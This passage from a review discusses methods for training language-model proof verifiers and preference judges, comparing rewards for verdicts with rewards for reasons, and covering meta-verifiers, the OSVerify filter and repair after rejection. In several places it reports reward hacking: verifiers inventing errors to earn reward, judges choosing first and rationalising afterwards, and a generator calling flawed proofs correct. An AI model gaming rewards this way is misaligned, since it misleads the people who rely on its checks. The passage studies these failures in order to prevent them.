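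To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses on the same three-level scale. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Unlike the judge in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, it has no expert notes to consult. Its grade became a third factor in the reward:

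*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

An invented error now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognizes it and grades the analysis 0, even when the verifier's score is right.

On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The higher grades may overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier that graded the analyses also supplied the training reward. The verifier may have learned partly to write analyses that this meta-verifier grades highly. The averages also include correct proofs, where a good analysis may have no error to report, so they don't show how often the verifier invented errors in flawed proofs.

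In the second result, the extra factor made no difference to verdict accuracy, so it would neither have helped nor hurt a developer who wanted only a filter. That is mildly reassuring, because a reward that gives nothing for a lucky catch discourages a verifier from rejecting a proof on suspicion alone, which could have made it a worse filter.

Shao and colleagues had other uses for the analyses. When they asked their proof generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for both parts:

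*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 *R*_Y + 0.24 *R*_Z)

*R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and *R*_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which is again *R*_score × *R*_meta. A generator earns 0 if it writes a worthless proof and calls it correct, 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaw instead, and 1 if it writes a correct proof and assesses it accurately. Without *R*_meta, it could get 0.24 for a worthless proof by scoring it 0, whatever reason it gave.

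### Better verdicts from a reward for reasons

Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training two versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model. They rewarded the first for the verdict alone and the second on their four-level scale, which also depends on how well the reasons match the experts' notes. They then added further improvements to the second version one at a time. The table gives the results on 94 held-out proofs, scored only on verdicts.

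| Verifier | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts | 67.3% | 34.5% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 69.0 |
| With more annotated hard proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as correct examples | 77.0% | 18.6% | 79.1 |
| With rejection if any of eight checks rejects | 85.0% | 20.6% | 82.1 |

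Rewarding verdicts raised the catch rate by 15.7 points, but it also raised the false-rejection rate by 10.6 points, so the verifier became both stricter and more accurate. Rewarding reasons as well raised the catch rate by another 4.8 points without more false rejections, which suggests that the verifier got better at telling wrong proofs from correct ones. The comparison also avoids the circularity in Shao and colleagues' result, because the meta-verifier plays no part in the final scores.

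However, the sample is very small. If about half of the 94 proofs are wrong, as in the full benchmark, 4.8 points is a little over two proofs, so a second training run could easily reverse the order. Kong and colleagues added repaired proofs because their training data contained too many wrong proofs. This raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points, while rewarding reasons raised it by 2.6.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kong and colleagues' judge could compare each objection with an expert's description of the error, which may have made its reward more informative. Their scale also gives half credit for a lucky catch, so it penalizes bad reasons less than a reward calculated as a product, which can fall to zero. Neither study varied these features separately.

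### Evidence from preference judges

A larger comparison comes from a related task, in which a judge reads two responses to a request and chooses the better one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 model as judges. They trained each size twice, changing only the reward. The first reward depended on whether the judge chose the response that people had preferred. The second multiplied the first by a score for the judge's reasons, which was higher if the reasons matched those of the human annotators and if the matching reasons came near the top of the judge's list.

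The combined reward raised average verdict accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for the smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger one.

When training rewarded only the judge's choices, its reasons became worse than they had been before training. The untrained model's reasons covered about 25% of the reasons humans gave. That share fell to 21% with the choice-only reward and rose to 37% with the combined reward. Under the choice-only reward, the proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, so the judge seemed to be choosing a response first and then praising it.

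During training, both versions earned almost the same reward for their choices. The difference in accuracy appeared on the separate benchmarks. This is expected if right reasons matter, but the difference could also have arisen because the human reasons gave the second judge more information about each example. Additional preference labels might have helped as much.

Rewarding the judge only for its reasons failed. Because the reward did not depend on the judge's choice, the judge learned to make choices that were inconsistent with its reasoning.

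Wang and colleagues also used the two versions of the larger model as judges to train a writing model. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the model trained with the second judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the model trained with the first scored 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error margins. The writing model received only the judges' preferences, so any benefit from better reasons must have come through better verdicts. This fits the earlier idealized result that reasons make no difference to training if the verdicts are the same.

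It is uncertain how far these findings apply to verifiers of solutions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that preference judges often make the right choice with a flawed critique, but that models solving competition problems rarely reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. It attributes this rarity to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. A verifier of mathematics solutions still has only two verdicts to choose from, so in this respect its task is closer to the preference judge's.

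A third experiment used verifiers that check whether an image fits its description. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the verifier draw a box around whatever was wrong, and a program scored the box by its overlap with the correct one, so no judge had to read the reasons. Multiplying the rewards for the verdict and the box raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 65.4% to 67.1%. Treating the two as separate tasks raised it to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplication wastes information, because a good box gets no reward when the verdict is wrong. However, the 65.4% is the model's accuracy before training, so these figures don't separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of further training on verdicts.

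### A filter that checks its own objections

Even when nobody reads the reasons, a filter may make better decisions by checking them internally. Nie and colleagues built OSVerify on this idea. Its goal is one-sided verification, the highest possible catch rate with a false-rejection rate of at most τ. The cap τ protects correct solutions, which may be rare and valuable. It also limits the work left for experts. If *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, the formula given at the start implies that experts read, on average, at most

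1 + (1 − catch rate) / [*p*(1 − τ)]

candidates for each correct one.

Voting, the usual approach, rejects a solution if enough repeated verdicts go against it. OSVerify uses these steps instead:

1. A model divides the solution into two parts, and may divide each of those again.
2. For the whole solution and for each part, a proposer lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution.
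3. A validator examines one proposed error at a time, with the full problem and solution in view. It labels the error *not real*, *minor* or *substantial*.
4. The validator repeats this 16 times for each error, and the share of "substantial" labels becomes that error's score.
5. OSVerify rejects the solution if its highest-scoring error reaches a threshold.

The proposer can err towards raising too many objections, because an invented one does no harm unless the validator confirms it. Nie and colleagues expected checking a specific objection to be easier than searching a whole solution for errors. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b separated substantial errors from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, compared with 0.68 when it separated wrong solutions from correct ones. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the errors, so the 0.90 figure depends on its judgement.

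The table shows the catch rates with gpt-oss-120b and a 5% cap on false rejections. Putnam100 contains undergraduate competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

| Test set | Voting on verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

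If one candidate in ten is correct and the filter rejects 5% of the correct ones, experts would read about 6.8 candidates per correct solution with voting, 3.8 with OSVerify and 2.0 with the trained validator, based on the Putnam100 figures.

More computation doesn't explain OSVerify's gain over voting. Voting hardly improved between 16 and 64 verdicts. With about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting caught 41.4% of the wrong Putnam100 solutions, while OSVerify, with settings chosen for that budget, caught 86.2%.

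A more serious concern is that Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for the main results on the test solutions themselves, which makes all the figures optimistic. They also set thresholds on 100 separate correct solutions, with a target of rejecting at most 5% of correct solutions. OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 wrong Putnam100 solutions and rejected 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting caught none, because even unanimous votes to reject were too common among correct solutions to meet the target safely.

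Another weakness is that the correct Putnam100 solutions are official ones, while language models wrote all the wrong ones. A verifier could benefit from the difference in style. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because models wrote all of its solutions. OSVerify's advantage there was smaller but still 15.5 points.

### How many of OSVerify's catches are genuine

These catch rates depend only on verdicts. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of OSVerify's rejections are based on a real error, even though the system records the objection for each one.

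The false-rejection cap allows a rough estimate of the share of catches that were lucky. If the validator confirms false objections as often in wrong solutions as in correct ones, the guessing correction puts that share at only about 2%, given a catch rate of 70.4% and a false-rejection rate of 5%. The assumption is doubtful on Putnam100, however, because a clumsy model-written solution may attract more false objections than a polished official one.

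Nie and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the validity of the objections affects the verdicts. To train the validator, they needed examples of real errors. They gave a model the reference answer, had it check each error proposed for a wrong solution, and kept only the errors it confirmed in at least three of five attempts. They also trained a version without this check, which in effect learned from lucky catches, because an invented error could count as real merely because the solution was wrong.

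With the 5% cap, the check raised the catch rate from 84.8% to 89.6% on Putnam100, from 82.6% to 83.2% on Hard2Verify and from 60.0% to 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval. These gains are modest, with the largest amounting to about three solutions. A validator trained on the unchecked errors still did far better than voting on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* shows that better objections don't always improve every measure of the verdicts. Its method rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checks them one by one. After eight runs on Hard2Verify, it flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof than a model that judged the original proof. When scored on whole proofs, it found more of the wrong ones, but its precision was not consistently higher. One false objection is enough to reject a correct proof,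 so removing any others makes no difference to a filter, though a person reading the objections would notice the improvement.

Nie and colleagues also applied their validator to this method's objections. On Hard2Verify, with the 5% cap, the catch rate rose from 89.6% with voting to 94.4% with the validator.

They also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after revision. The objections were the useful output here, because a bare rejection wouldn't have shown the researchers what to correct and might have suggested that their theorems were false. The account doesn't include the number of false objections the experts had to read.

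### What happens after a rejection

In repair, a rejection leads to another attempt, and its value depends on what the new attempt changes. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B then each reviewed all 100 solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and revised its work once.

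| Outcome of a rejection | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer corrected | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answer spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Self-review had by far the highest catch rate. It caught 85% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only 2%. The gain of 12 correct answers with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant, but self-review's gain of six and the difference between the two gains are not.

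The same counts also show how well each reviewer works as a filter. Of the 41 answers that self-review accepted, 34 were correct (83%). Of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b accepted, 51 were correct (71%). On these figures, a developer who could keep generating solutions until one passed would prefer self-review, while a developer with one revision per problem would probably prefer gpt-oss-20b. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gpt-oss-20b, because 16% of its reviews were cut short and counted as acceptances.

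The change in accuracy after one round of repair is

(1 − *p*) × catch rate × ρ − *p* × false-rejection rate × δ

where *p* is the solver's original accuracy, ρ is the share of caught wrong solutions that the revision corrects, and δ is the share of falsely rejected correct solutions that it spoils. For self-review, ρ was 9 out of 41 and δ was 3 out of 18. For gpt-oss-20b, ρ was 12 out of 27. Unlike the formulas for filtering, this one contains two quantities that verdicts cannot determine, and both may depend on the verifier's reasons.

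A false reason caused one of the three spoiled answers. The problem involved counting circles, and Gemini correctly answered 17. When reviewing its solution, Gemini wrote that 17 sets of three points need not give 17 distinct circles, and cited the nine-point circle, a well-known result about triangles, to argue that there must be fewer. It then changed the answer to 7 because of this objection.

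Gemini's self-review rejected 18 correct answers, but in 15 of those cases the revision gave the same answer again. If Gemini had changed all 18, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved without review. Tanveer concludes that the rate of damage can be low even when the reviewer is poor, because the solver rarely changes its answers. Tanveer also stresses that all three answers Gemini did change became wrong, but this was inevitable, since each problem had only one correct number.

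The study doesn't establish how much the reasons mattered. It did not grade the critiques, so the 23 wrong answers that self-review turned into other wrong answers could have followed either false objections or sound ones on problems that Gemini couldn't solve. Reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not check the early steps of a long one. Most importantly, there was no version in which Gemini was told only that its answer was wrong, so some of the 12 corrections might have come from a second attempt alone, as Stechly and colleagues found on most of their planning and puzzle tasks.

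*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern across a wider range of systems. When a model flagged an error on a nontrivial problem, its replacement answer was wrong more than half the time. The paper warns that methods which flag more errors send more solutions into a correction process that usually fails. But replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't reduce accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, 15 of the 28 rejections still ended in a wrong answer, but the system gained 12 points because it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones.

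A true reason can also fail to help if the solver ignores it. Tanveer cites work by Yang and colleagues in which one arrangement of models had a more precise reviewer than another (0.861 compared with 0.644) but produced worse final answers, because its critiques changed the solution less often. Shao and colleagues saw proofs improve over repeated rounds of self-assessment and revision, but did not compare verifiers trained with and without the reward for reasons, so nobody has shown whether raising the quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 made them more useful for repair. A direct test would give a solver the same rejected solutions with a true reason, a false reason or no reason, and count the corrections with each.
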